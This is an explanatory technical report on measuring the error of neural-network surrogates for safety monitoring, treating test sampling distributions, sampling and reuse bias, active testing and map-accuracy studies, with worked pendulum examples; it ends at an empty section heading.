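# Testing a learned surrogate on uniformly sampled states: error estimates, skewed training data and rare unsafe states

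## What is a learned surrogate, and what counts as its error?

A learned surrogate is a fast model, usually a neural network, that engineers train to imitate a slow but trusted computation. The slow computation may be a physics simulator, a numerical equation solver or a model checker (a program that works out whether a system can violate a stated requirement). Surrogates are useful for monitoring the safety of drones, cars and medical devices, where software may have only milliseconds to judge whether the machine is heading for a failure.

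Because a surrogate only approximates the original computation, anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it is wrong. The usual method is to draw a sample of test states, label each one with the slow computation and count the disagreements. The resulting error estimate depends on how the states are drawn. Training samples often deliberately include extra dangerous states, which can otherwise be rare, and a test sample skewed in the same way measures the error for the wrong mix of states. A common remedy is to draw the test states uniformly, so that the chance of drawing a state from any part of the range of possible states is proportional to that part's size.

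### States, labels and the oracle

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, trained small neural networks to do a model checker's work on three standard problems, and their definitions serve well here. A state is a list of numbers that fixes the condition of a system at one instant. The state space is the set of all states about which a user may query the surrogate, usually a bounded box with one side per variable. Some states are failures in themselves, such as a quadcopter at zero altitude, and together they form the unsafe set U. The question about any state s is whether the system, starting from s, can reach U within a time bound T. If it can, s is positive and its label b(s) is 1. Otherwise s is negative and b(s) is 0. (Usage varies: in a 2023 tutorial by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, "positive" means that the system satisfies its safety requirement,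 which is the reverse.)

The oracle is the slow, trusted procedure that supplies b(s). Phan, Paoletti and colleagues used two kinds in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018). When a state has only one possible future, they used a simulator to run the system from s up to time T and check whether it enters U. When several futures are possible, one run is generally not enough, so they used dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers. They first used it to try to prove that no trajectory from s reaches U, which would make s negative. If that failed, they tried to prove that s is positive. Both attempts can fail, because some of dReal's verdicts hold only up to a numerical tolerance. They planned to mark such states positive as a precaution, but none came up in their experiments. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with sudden jumps between modes, and outside fairly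 restrictive classes no algorithm can decide reachability for all of them, so some such compromise is hard to avoid.

An oracle is also only as accurate as its model of the machine. The 2017 definition, for instance, counts a failure only if it appears at one of the simulator's time steps. In this report, a surrogate's error means its disagreement with the oracle. If the oracle's model of a quadcopter is wrong, the surrogate learns the mistake and the test will not reveal it.

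### Why a network replaces the oracle at run time

Running a model checker while the machine operates would give precise answers, to the extent that the model is accurate, but Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, judge that it takes too much computation for real applications. With a surrogate, the oracle does this work in advance by labeling some tens of thousands of states, and a network trains on them. Training took Phan and colleagues between 2 and 19 seconds for 20,000 samples. Each query then requires one pass through a fixed network, typically with three hidden layers of ten neurons, and takes about a millisecond however complicated the system's future is.

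How much time this saves depends on the oracle and the hardware. It saves the most where a state has many possible futures and the oracle must account for all of them. *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) compares a numerical solver with neural networks for computing the equilibrium of magnetically confined plasma. The solver took 10.2 seconds per case on an ordinary processor, and the most accurate network took 1.16 milliseconds on a graphics card, fast enough for feedback control roughly a thousand times a second. On the ordinary processor, the same network took 5.9 seconds, so most of the speedup came from its ability to use the graphics card.

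Oracles have also become faster. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a grid to compute the set of states from which a disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. This used to take minutes to hours per case. *HJRNO* (2025) describes a network that approximates the result in about a millisecond. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, have since reduced the time for the grid computation to 9 milliseconds for a three-variable problem and 16 for a four-variable one, on a single workstation graphics card. For systems that small, the oracle can now run inside the control loop, which weakens the case for a surrogate, particularly since a learned result is harder to certify.

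The computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a surrogate is still useful for larger systems. The four-variable grid had 31 points per side, or about a million cells. The seven-variable quadcopter of the 2017 study would need about 27 billion cells at the same resolution, and the 2018 study included a helicopter model with 29 variables.

### The pendulum

The running example is one of the 2017 case studies, an inverted pendulum. A cart moves back and forth under a pole to keep it upright. The state has two variables, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and its angular velocity ω. In scaled units the motion follows

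θ′ = ω,  ω′ = sin θ − u cos θ,

where u is the force that the controller applies. The pole has failed once it leans more than π/4, or 45 degrees, to either side. Phan and colleagues drew states from the box with θ between −π/4 and π/4 and ω between −1.5 and 1.5, and set the time bound to 5. No state in the box is itself a failure. A positive state is one from which the pole will pass 45 degrees within the time bound, despite the controller.

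This system is simple enough to check by hand. Over most of the box the controller applies u = (2ω + θ + sin θ)/cos θ. Substituting this into the second equation cancels the sine and leaves ω′ = −2ω − θ, the equation of a damped spring, whose solution is

θ(t) = (θ₀ + (θ₀ + ω₀)t)e^(−t).

A pole that starts at θ₀ = 0.5 with ω₀ = 1.0 swings out to 0.770 radians, or 44.1 degrees, and comes back, so the state is negative. With the same velocity but θ₀ = 0.55, the pole reaches 46.6 degrees, so that state is positive. The positive states fill two wedges in opposite corners of the box, where the pole already leans a long way and is still moving outward. A surrogate has to learn the edges of those wedges, and most of its mistakes lie close to them.

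By the same formula, the wedges cover about 12.3% of the box. Phan and colleagues found that 12.5% of 10,000 uniform draws were positive, which agrees within sampling error. The two figures should be close because the share of uniform draws that land in a region estimates the region's share of the volume.

A pendulum is a useful example because the right answers are easy to see, though a surrogate is hardly necessary for it, since one short simulation labels any state.

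### Error under a target distribution

A surrogate may be right in one part of the state space and wrong in another, so a single error figure makes sense only once someone has said how much each part counts. The target distribution p does this. It is the distribution over states for which the error is meant to be known. Write f(s) for the surrogate's label and L for a loss, a number that expresses how bad it is to output f(s) when the oracle's label is b(s). The error is then the expected loss,

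R_p(f) = E[L(f(s), b(s))], with s drawn from p.

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R_p(f) is the probability that the surrogate mislabels a state drawn from p, and accuracy is 1 minus that probability. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, state the monitoring problem in this form and note that wrong answers are tolerable at states with zero probability under the distribution. The same formula works with other losses. A loss that is 1 only when a positive state is labeled negative counts misses (false negatives), and one that is 1 only when a negative state is labeled positive counts false alarms (false positives). When U stands for crashes, misses are worse than false alarms, and a designer could give them more weight in L. If the surrogate returns a number rather than a label, L might be the squared difference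 from the oracle's number.

The formula does not specify p. In their 2023 tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues leave the choice to the application and mention two candidates: a uniform distribution over a bounded state space, and a distribution that reflects how often the system visits each state as it runs. These differ a good deal for the pendulum. A uniform p gives a patch of states near 40 degrees the same weight as a patch of the same size around the upright position, although a pendulum under a working controller spends most of its time near upright.

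### Two miss rates

An error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. One network in the 2017 study, with a single hidden layer and 20,000 training samples, had a reported false-negative rate of 0.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.03% on the 10,000 pendulum test states. With 12.5% of those states positive, the counts are as follows.

| | Surrogate's label: positive | Surrogate's label: negative | Total |
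|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's label: positive | 1,230 | 20 (misses) | 1,250 |
| Oracle's label: negative | 3 (false alarms) | 8,747 | 8,750 |

Twenty misses are 0.2% of all 10,000 states. They are 1.6% of the 1,250 positive ones. The smaller figure is the overall miss rate, the chance that a state drawn from p is both dangerous and overlooked. The larger is the miss rate among positives, the chance that the surrogate overlooks a state given that it is dangerous. The two are linked by

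overall miss rate = share of positive states × miss rate among positives,

here 0.125 × 1.6% = 0.2%.

The 2017 and 2018 papers divide the number of false negatives by the number of all test states, so their false-negative rates are overall miss rates. Readers can easily misread them, because in most of statistics and medicine "false-negative rate" means the rate among positives. Dividing by all test states also makes figures from different systems hard to compare. The rate among positives is eight times the printed rate for the pendulum, but only about 1.4 times for the quadcopter, where 72% of uniform test states were positive.

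The gap widens as positive states become rarer. On the pendulum, a surrogate that labels every state negative would have an accuracy of 87.5% and an unacceptable overall miss rate of 12.5%. On a system where one state in a thousand is positive, it would have an accuracy of 99.9% and an overall miss rate of 0.1%, half that of the pendulum network above. Its miss rate among positives would be 100% in both cases. An overall miss rate is therefore of little use for judging safety unless the share of positive states is also reported.

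### What "unbiased" means, and who chooses the test states

Nobody can compute R_p(f) exactly for a realistic system, since that would take the oracle's label at every state. The tester instead draws n states from p, obtains their labels and averages the loss. This average is an unbiased estimate of R_p(f) for any n, which means that its mean over many repeated test sets would approach the true value. The estimate from a single test set can still be inaccurate. The 0.2% above has a 99% confidence interval from 0.113% to 0.353%, so the true rate could plausibly be more than 1.5 times the estimate.

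The argument requires the surrogate to be final before it is tested. If a developer tries twenty networks and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will make the network look better than it is, because the score is partly due to luck on that particular sample. Phan and colleagues say they avoided choosing the number of layers and neurons to suit the test set.

They draw test states uniformly "to obtain an unbiased evaluation". This is correct if the target distribution is uniform, which they take for granted. The same test set would generally give a biased estimate of the error on the states that a running pendulum visits. Uniform sampling does keep the skew of the training data out of the test set. The two pendulum training sets were enriched with extra positive states, so that positive states made up 35% and 41% of them, compared with 12.5% of the test set.

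Testers can choose the distribution p before drawing any states only because they have an oracle that will label any state on request, including one that no real pendulum has ever been in. They would not have this choice with field data. A log from a working pendulum would hold thousands of nearly upright states and perhaps none from the wedges, and its owner could not collect more from the wedges without putting the machine at risk. Logged states also arrive in sequence, each much like the one before. In 2021, Cairoli and colleagues compared independent samples with such sequences. They considered the sequences closer to real operation, but the dependence between neighbouring states violates an assumption behind their statistical guarantees. It also means that 10,000 consecutive readings can carry far less information about a surrogate's error than 10,000 independent draws.

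## Why does it matter where the test states come from?

A skewed test set often makes a surrogate look better than it is, but it can also make it look worse. A short calculation gives the direction and size of this error.

### Draws from the target distribution

Let L(s) be short for L(f(s), b(s)), the loss at state s. The average loss over independent draws s₁, …, sₙ from p is unbiased because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

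E[(L(s₁) + … + L(sₙ))/n] = (E[L(s₁)] + … + E[L(sₙ)])/n = R_p(f).

Each term equals R_p(f) because each state on its own follows p. This step doesn't require the states to be independent, though independence affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from R_p(f).

The surrogate must also be final before the test states are drawn. If training used s₁, then f depends on s₁, and E[L(s₁)] in the same equation is no longer the error of one particular surrogate at a random state. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) give both conditions in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*: the data must be independent draws from the population and independent of the model's parameters.

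An unbiased estimate can still mislead most of the people who use it. Take a surrogate with a true error rate of 0.34% and test sets of 100 states. About 71% of those test sets will contain no errors at all, and the rest will give an error rate of 1% or more. The mean is right, but the typical result is flattering. This may be part of the reason why *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010) warns that small test samples can give results that are too optimistic. ("Metamodel" is another common name for a surrogate.)

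### Draws from another distribution

Suppose the test states come from a sampling distribution q instead. Define the density ratio w(s) = q(s)/p(s), which is above 1 where q draws states more often than p would and below 1 where it draws them less often. The average loss now estimates

E_q[L] = ∫ q(s)L(s) ds = ∫ p(s)w(s)L(s) ds = E_p[wL].

The mean of w under p is 1, because ∫ p(s)w(s) ds = ∫ q(s) ds = 1. Subtracting the error that the tester wanted to know gives

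E_q[L] − E_p[L] = E_p[wL] − E_p[w]E_p[L] = Cov_p(w, L).

The bias is the covariance, under the target distribution, between how heavily q samples a state and how large the surrogate's error is there. If q favours states that the surrogate gets wrong, the covariance is positive and the estimated error is too high; if it favours states that the surrogate gets right, the estimate is too low. The bias is zero when the two are uncorrelated, so even a very skewed test set would not bias the estimate for a surrogate that was equally accurate everywhere.

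The formula does not depend on the number of test states. Drawing more states from q brings the estimate closer to E_q[L] and narrows the confidence interval, but E_q[L] is the wrong quantity to estimate.

The identity assumes that q never draws a state that p rules out. Breaking this assumption can change the measured error rate. Phan and colleagues excluded unsafe states from their samples in 2018, because a state that is already a failure is trivially positive. If 30% of a test set were such states and the surrogate labeled them all correctly, an error rate of 0.34% would drop to 0.24%.

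A real surrogate's accuracy varies across the state space. In their 2017 study, Phan and colleagues divided the pendulum's box into a 20 × 20 grid and tested one network on 10,000 uniform draws from each cell. The network was 99.99% accurate over the whole box. Accuracy was 100% in most cells, but in the worst ones, on the border between positive and negative states, the lower end of its confidence interval fell to about 97%. A tester could therefore have measured an error of zero or of a few percent for the same network, depending on where they drew the states.

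### Two surrogates on three test sets

The covariance is easy to work out if q and p differ only in their share of positive states, so that the positive states in both are equally hard, and likewise the negative ones. Let m be the miss rate among positives and a the false-alarm rate among negatives. With a share π of positive states, the error rate is πm + (1 − π)a. Changing the share from π_p to π_q therefore produces a bias of

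(π_q − π_p)(m − a).

For the pendulum, 12.5% of uniform draws were positive, compared with 34.85% of the smaller enriched training set. One hypothetical surrogate, the low-alarm surrogate, misses 2% of positive states and raises false alarms on 0.1% of negative ones. Another, the high-alarm surrogate, misses only 0.1% of positive states but raises false alarms on 1% of negative ones. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical log of normal operation in which one state in a thousand is positive.

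| Test states | Share positive | Error of low-alarm surrogate | Error of high-alarm surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12.5% | 0.34% | 0.89% |
| Enriched | 34.85% | 0.76% | 0.69% |
| Normal operation | 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

If the target distribution is uniform, the enriched test set overstates the low-alarm surrogate's error by more than a factor of two and understates the high-alarm surrogate's error. The skew is the same for both, so the difference comes from the surrogates' patterns of mistakes. The enriched test set also reverses their ranking, since the low-alarm surrogate has the lower error on uniform states but the higher error on enriched ones. Their errors are equal when 32% of the test states are positive.

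The log of normal operation is strongly optimistic about the low-alarm surrogate. It gives an error of 0.10%, less than a third of the uniform figure, although the surrogate still misses one positive state in fifty. The misses have almost vanished from the average because the log contains so few positive states. (If normal operation were itself the target distribution, 0.10% would be the correct answer.)

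For other surrogates, a test set that leaves out most dangerous states could understate the error far more than one enriched with them. Since E_q[L] = E_p[wL] and the loss is never negative, the measured error must lie between the smallest and largest values of w times the uniform error. For the enriched set, w is 0.74 on negative states and 2.79 on positive ones, so a test could understate the uniform error by at most 26% and overstate it by a factor of up to 2.79. For the log, w is 1.14 on negative states and 0.008 on positive ones, so a test could overstate the uniform error by at most 14% but understate it by a factor of up to 125, which would happen if all the surrogate's mistakes were misses.

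Enrichment lowers a surrogate's measured error only if a is larger than m. The pendulum has seven negative states for every positive one, so the surrogate would need to make more than seven false alarms for each miss. Phan and colleagues tested seven kinds of classifier on the pendulum in 2017, each at two training sizes, and none that made any mistakes came close to that ratio. All of those would have had a higher measured error on the enriched mix. The error of the network with 20 misses and 3 false alarms would have risen from 0.23% to 0.67% on the mix of its own training set, in which 40.8% of states were positive.

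The quadcopter data are an example in the other direction. About 47% of the training states were positive, compared with 72% of uniform draws. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had an error of 2.96% on the uniform test states, with a higher error rate on positive states than on negative ones. On a test set with the same share of positive states as its training set, its error would have been about 2.7%, which slightly understates the error on uniform states.

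All these figures depend on the assumption that only the class mix differs, but real enrichment usually changes more than that. Phan and colleagues drew their extra pendulum states from a small region around each positive state they found. Near the edge of a wedge, some of those extra states would be negative, and these are the negative states a surrogate is most likely to get wrong. Positive states at the edge would also get fewer extra neighbours than those deep inside a wedge. The first effect makes the enriched set harder and the second makes it easier, so the bias could be larger or smaller than the simple formula gives. A log of normal operation would probably have easier negative states than a uniform sample, since most of them would be close to upright, and this would make the surrogate look even better on the log.

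### Test sets that are too hard

Biased test data tends to make a model look better than it is when people collect the data for convenience, such as logs of a machine that nearly always works. This is less likely when someone chose the test cases because they were difficult or informative.

In active testing, for example, a tester may want to spend expensive labels on the inputs that seem most informative, often those where the model is least certain. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Active Testing* on a neural network that classifies pictures of clothing. Across 692 runs, a simple average of the loss on the chosen pictures clearly overestimated the network's error. In the notation above, w and L were positively correlated, because uncertain inputs tend to be harder than average. Kossen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for overconfident models, which would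 also distort comparisons between models.

More recent work treats the bias of the simple average as established. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) cites it as the reason for using a different estimator, which removes the bias by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be chosen. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) build on the same estimator in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*.

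Engineers can run into the same problem without looking at the surrogate's uncertainty. When each run of a simulator is slow, it is natural to place the test points in the gaps between the training points, to avoid wasting runs on regions that the training data already cover. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues, who work on surrogates for simulation codes, including some used in nuclear safety, point out in *Model predictivity assessment* (2022) that errors at such points tend to be the worst possible ones. The average squared error there therefore tends to overestimate the error over the whole input space. An engineer who wants a cautious figure might not mind this, but it could also lead engineers to reject a surrogate that is good enough.

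### Reusing the training states

When people suspect that test results are too good, they are often worried about a different problem, testing a model on data that helped to train it. Farquhar and colleagues call the result overfitting bias and distinguish it from the statistical bias that comes from sampling the wrong distribution. The plainer names used here are reuse bias and sampling bias.

Testing a surrogate on its training states can be worthless even when those states came from exactly the right distribution, with no sampling bias. As an extreme example, suppose a surrogate stores the label of every training state and labels every other state negative. If it is trained on 10,000 uniform draws from the pendulum's box and tested on the same 10,000 states, it makes no mistakes. On fresh uniform draws, it misses every positive state, an error of 12.5%.

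Now train the same kind of surrogate on the enriched set. Its error on its own training states is again zero. On fresh states from the enriched distribution it would be 34.85%, and on fresh uniform states 12.5%. In general, if the training states come from q,

training error − R_p(f) = [training error − R_q(f)] + [R_q(f) − R_p(f)],

where R_q(f) is the expected loss on fresh states from q. The first bracket is the reuse bias and the other is the sampling bias, Cov_p(w, L). In this example they are −34.85 and +22.35 percentage points, which add up to −12.5.

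Reuse bias almost always makes the error estimate too low, because training fits the surrogate to the same states it is tested on. The size of the bias depends on how closely the surrogate can fit individual states. It may be slight for a small network trained on 20,000 states, but it can be severe for a large network trained on few. Sampling bias can make the estimate too low or too high, and it is just as large whether or not the surrogate was trained on the test states.

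### Opposite signs in active learning

In active learning, the model being trained helps choose which examples to label next. These are usually surprising or difficult examples, so their average loss overestimates the error on the whole population. Overfitting lowers this average. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two biases usually have opposite signs, and argued that this explains a puzzling result about training.

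They first checked the sampling bias alone. They used actively chosen points to estimate the error of models fixed in advance, so that no reuse was possible. One model was a linear regression on artificial data that did not follow a straight line. The other was a Bayesian neural network (a network with a probability distribution over its weights) with about 80,000 parameters. They tested the network on MNIST's handwritten digits, altered to have uneven classes and some wrong labels, and on FashionMNIST's clothing pictures. The simple average overestimated the error, but a reweighted average did not. The bias was small on FashionMNIST.

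They then trained models with each kind of average as the objective. The unbiased version produced better linear regression models, and the fitted line was close to the best possible after only a few labels. For the neural network, removing the bias made the results slightly worse. Results were similar on FashionMNIST, on a class-balanced version of MNIST and with a different way of approximating the Bayesian network, although in one of these settings the correction made little difference.

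To explain this, they measured the gap between each trained model's true error and its reweighted training loss, which isolates the effect of overfitting. For linear regression, the gap was small compared with the sampling bias. For the network on MNIST, it was about as large as the sampling bias and opposite in sign. On FashionMNIST, it was much larger. They concluded that the two biases partly cancel in neural networks, so choosing difficult examples works as a crude guard against overfitting. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, repeats this explanation but presents it as a hypothesis.

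In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation. If it is right, a neural network that overfits very little should benefit from the correction, as linear regression did. They used networks that tend to fit simple functions at first and more complex ones as labels arrive, and they repeated each experiment 40 times. The simple average again overestimated the error, and these networks overfitted less than standard ones, but training with the correction did not improve them.

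Murray and colleagues suggest instead that reweighting removes a bias but makes the training objective noisier, and that the added noise may offset the benefit. They also dispute that the two biases cancel. Farquhar and colleagues measured one bias on training data and the other on separate data, so the two are not directly comparable. Overfitting is part of the variance in a model's predictions, which adds to expected error whatever the bias is. The linear experiment chose its points almost deterministically, which comes close to violating the correction's requirement that every point have some chance of being chosen.

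This challenge is reasonable but does not settle the matter. The paper mostly says that sampling bias is larger than overfitting bias in these networks, at least for some datasets, but one sentence says the reverse. If the reverse is true, Farquhar and colleagues would also have predicted that the correction makes little difference. The contrast between linear regression and neural networks may also have a simpler explanation. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) illustrates that skewed sampling harms a model that cannot represent the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, but does little harm to one that can.

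The dispute is about what makes a better model, not about the signs of the two biases in an error estimate. The equation in the previous section shows that the biases offset each other when both are present. A training error on difficult examples could even be close to the true error by luck, but it would be unwise to count on this, because nothing makes the two biases equal in size. Once the model is final and the test data are fresh, the reuse bias is gone, so it no longer offsets the sampling bias. Kossen and colleagues make this point about testing, and Farquhar considers removing the sampling bias the only sensible course when evaluating a fixed model.

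### Why a held-out split is not enough

The standard way to avoid testing on training data is to set aside part of the data, perhaps a fifth, before training and test on that part. But if the whole sample came from q, a random fifth of it also comes from q, so the held-out average is an unbiased estimate of R_q(f). Holding out part of the enriched pendulum set would give the low-alarm surrogate an average error of 0.76%, although its error on uniform states is 0.34%. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every state is used for testing, has the same limitation.

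A random split may not remove all of the reuse bias. When enrichment adds a cluster of states around each positive one, the split will usually put some of a cluster's states in the training part and others in the test part, so those test states are nearly copies of training states. Keeping each cluster entirely in one part would fix this, but the test part would still have the wrong mix of states.

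*Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. (Its "surrogate" is an easily obtained indicator of a disease, such as a diagnostic code, not a learned model.) Researchers who want to train a classifier for a rare condition often select records with a code that suggests the condition, pay clinicians to label them, and then split the labeled records into training and test sets. Tan and Heagerty warn that accuracy estimates from the test set are typically biased unless that set is a random draw from all patients or the analysis corrects for the selection.

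This applies even to the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The AUC would not change if the selection altered only the proportion of cases. But patients with a suspicious code differ from other patients in other ways, so the selection also changes which cases and non-cases end up in the sample.

In their own study of spinal fractures, Tan and Heagerty used two separate samples of 500 patients. In the training sample, half the patients had a suspicious code and 47% had a fracture. The validation sample represented the whole group of patients, and 10% had a fracture. Phan and colleagues used the same design for their pendulum data. Clinicians had to read 500 more reports for Tan and Heagerty's second sample, whereas labeling a second sample with a simulator as the oracle takes only computing time.

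## What have experiments shown about the choice of test states?

The 2017 and 2018 papers by Phan and colleagues report high accuracies on six systems, but neither tests the same surrogate on different distributions of states, so they don't show how much the choice of test states matters. Researchers who make environmental maps have come closer to such a comparison in simulations where they know a model's true error and can check an estimate against it.

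### Three systems with uniform test sets

In 2017, Phan and colleagues trained surrogates for the pendulum, for a model of a neuron whose voltage resets each time it fires, and for a quadcopter. For each system they made training sets of 10,000 and 20,000 states and a test set of 10,000 uniformly sampled states. They used only half of the test states to test surrogates trained on the smaller set. The accuracies below are for surrogates trained on 20,000 states.

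| System | Positive in training sets (10,000 / 20,000 states) | Positive in test set | Best accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 34.85% / 40.8% | 12.5% | 100% | 99.60% |
| Neuron | 53.97% / 54.02% | 54.73% | 99.82% | 98.73% |
| Quadcopter | 47.47% / 46.99% | 72.19% | 99.93% | 97.33% |

Only the pendulum follows the usual pattern, in which dangerous states are rare and the training set contains extra ones. The neuron's uniformly sampled states were already well balanced, so Phan and colleagues used them for training as well as testing. The quadcopter sets are harder to explain, because sampling more states around each positive one should not have lowered the positive share from 72% to 47%. Phan and colleagues may have added negative states instead, but they don't explain the drop.

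They compared seven types of classifier: two deep networks with different activation functions, a network with one hidden layer, a support vector machine, a decision tree and two ensembles of five networks that decide by majority vote. An ensemble of five networks of the same type had the best accuracy on every system, sometimes tied with another classifier. Its overall miss rate ranged from zero to 0.07%. Each member had its own training set, so the ensemble learned from more labeled states than any single network, which may explain part of its advantage. The best single networks were nearly as accurate, at 99.99% on the pendulum, 99.81% on the neuron and 99.89% on the quadcopter.

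While checking the effect of retraining one neuron network on its misses, Phan and colleagues also tested it on a second, independent set of 10,000 uniformly sampled states. Before retraining, the network made 19 mistakes on the first set and 22 on the second, a difference small enough to expect between two random samples from the same distribution.

### Matched training and test sets

In 2018, Phan and colleagues added a car's cruise controller, a powertrain model that controls an engine's air-fuel mixture, and a helicopter. They trained on 20,000 states, either drawn uniformly or balanced to contain equal numbers of positive and negative states. Unless they specified otherwise, the 10,000 test states came from the same distribution as the training states, so surrogates trained on balanced states were also tested on balanced states.

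The first two columns below give the accuracy of one type of deep network under this arrangement. The last two give its accuracy when tested on states that the running system is expected to visit.

| System | Uniform training and test | Balanced training and test | Uniform and dynamics-aware training, dynamics-aware test | Balanced and dynamics-aware training, dynamics-aware test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
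| Neuron | 99.81% | 99.83% | 99.91% | 99.80% |
| Pendulum | 99.98% | 99.89% | 99.93% | 99.88% |
| Quadcopter | 99.83% | 99.82% | 99.84% | 99.79% |
| Cruise control | 99.95% | 99.94% | 99.14% | 99.35% |
| Powertrain | 96.68% | 97.20% | 100% | 100% |
| Helicopter | 98.49% | 98.24% | 98.77% | 98.46% |

Accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point between uniform and balanced sampling. Phan and colleagues concluded that no sampling method had a clear advantage, "most likely because training and test sets are drawn from the same distribution". This explanation is reasonable. For example, balanced training might make a surrogate better at recognizing positive states and worse on negative ones, but a balanced test would also give the positive states more weight. Both surrogates would have to be tested on the same states to show which training method is better for a given use.

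The number of training states made a larger difference for the two hardest systems. With a million uniformly sampled training states instead of 20,000, accuracy rose from 98.49% to 99.92% for the helicopter and from 96.68% to 99.25% for the powertrain.

### A conflict between the two papers

Some of the 2018 results appear to be the 2017 results described differently. For the neuron and the quadcopter, the accuracies listed under uniform sampling match the 2017 figures to the last digit for all five types of classifier that appear in both papers. But the 2017 quadcopter surrogates were trained on sets that were about 47% positive, which can't have been uniform samples. If Phan and colleagues reused those results, the quadcopter figure in the "uniform" column comes from mismatched training and test sets.

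The counts of misses and false alarms are also swapped between the two papers. For the quadcopter's support vector machine, the 2017 paper reports 198 misses and 69 false alarms, while the 2018 paper reports 69 misses and 198 false alarms. The same reversal occurs for every shared classifier on both systems, and for the pendulum's decision tree. One of the papers must have the counts the wrong way round, but the published figures don't show which.

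This doesn't affect the accuracies, but it does affect any estimate of how a different class mix would change them. The 2017 results list all 17 of the pendulum support vector machine's mistakes as misses. If that is right, its error would rise from 0.17% on uniform states to about 0.55% on a test set with the class mix of its training set. If the mistakes were false alarms, its error would fall to about 0.12%. The conclusion that an enriched test set would have overstated the error of every pendulum surrogate that made mistakes therefore depends on the 2017 labels, as does the example of the network with 20 misses and 3 false alarms.

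### Testing on the states a system visits

Dynamics-aware sampling tries to draw each state as often as the running system will visit it. Phan and colleagues first drew starting states uniformly from the set in which the system can start. They followed randomly chosen trajectories from those states for longer than the time bound in the safety question and recorded the states visited. They then estimated a probability distribution from the recorded states, drew new states from it and labeled them with the oracle.

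The realism of the result depends on the assumed starting states, the length of the runs and how the random exploration chooses when a system could evolve in several ways. A cruise controller on real roads might visit a different mix of states.

Dynamics-aware samples usually contain very unequal numbers of positive and negative states, which makes them unsuitable as the only training data. Phan and colleagues therefore trained on 10,000 dynamics-aware states plus 10,000 uniform or balanced ones, but tested only on dynamics-aware states.

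Compared with uniform training and testing, accuracy rose from 96.68% to 100% for the powertrain (from 332 mistakes in 10,000 to none) and fell from 99.95% to 99.14% for cruise control (from 5 mistakes to 86). These changes are too large to be sampling noise, but the differences for the other four systems are less than two standard errors, so chance could explain them.

Phan and colleagues infer that the powertrain mostly visits states that are easy to classify. Nearly all of those states may have been negative, since a working controller should keep the mixture close to its target. If so, a surrogate that labeled every state negative would also score close to 100%. Phan and colleagues don't report the share of positive states or the miss rate for these tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the surrogate can detect positive states.

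They don't explain why accuracy fell in cruise control. Half of the training states came from the same distribution as the test states, which would normally help, so the visited states may be harder. But the new surrogate also had only half as many uniform training states as the old one, so the change in accuracy combines the effects of different test states and different training.

Neither paper holds the surrogate fixed and varies only the test distribution over the whole state space. The 2017 grid analysis comes closest, testing one network separately in small regions. In 2018, the dynamics-aware test states already had labels, so isolating the effect of the test distribution would have required little more than running the original uniformly trained networks on them.

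### Maps with a known error

Map-makers face a similar problem. To map the biomass of a forest, researchers measure it at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. The map's error is usually averaged over its whole area, so the target distribution is uniform over locations. But the measurements often come from a few well-studied places, much as enriched training states cluster around known failures.

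Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) simulated this problem in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They used an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, and treated its values for about 1.5 million one-kilometre cells as the truth. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 500 cells at a time, which lay on a regular grid, at random locations or in clusters, depending on the experiment. They then calculated each model's actual error by comparing its predictions with the truth in every cell.

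Wadoux and colleagues then compared this with four estimates. One used a separate random sample of 500 cells, and another used ordinary cross-validation, with random splits of the training data. The other two used spatial cross-validation, which keeps test points away from training points. One of these set aside whole blocks of the map, and the other excluded training points within 350 kilometres of each test point. They repeated the procedure 500 times for each arrangement of the training cells.

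The separate random sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little, even for models trained on clustered data. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were on a grid or at random locations, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error, and the version with the 350-kilometre exclusion zone did so greatly in every case.

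These results match what the covariance formula would predict. In a clustered sample, each test point usually has training points nearby, but most locations on the map don't, so the test oversamples easy locations. Spatial cross-validation oversamples hard ones because it tests only at locations far from the training data. Cross-validation also trains a new model for each split, so part of its bias could come from testing slightly different models. The comparison between the separate random sample and the full map avoids this problem because both measure the error of the same model.

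### Test states close to training states

Wadoux and colleagues argue that test locations can be close to training locations if the test locations are a random sample of the map. Some of the map's cells are close to training data, and a fair average should include them in proportion to their number. Some researchers had argued that a test location near a training location is not a fair test, because nearby places resemble each other.

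The same argument applies to a surrogate. After training on 20,000 states in the pendulum's two-dimensional box, most new states will be close to at least one training state. Removing these nearby states from the test set to make the test more independent would leave only unusually isolated states, and the measured error would probably be too high. Test states can be close to training states as long as they are new, independent draws.

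### The debate over map accuracy

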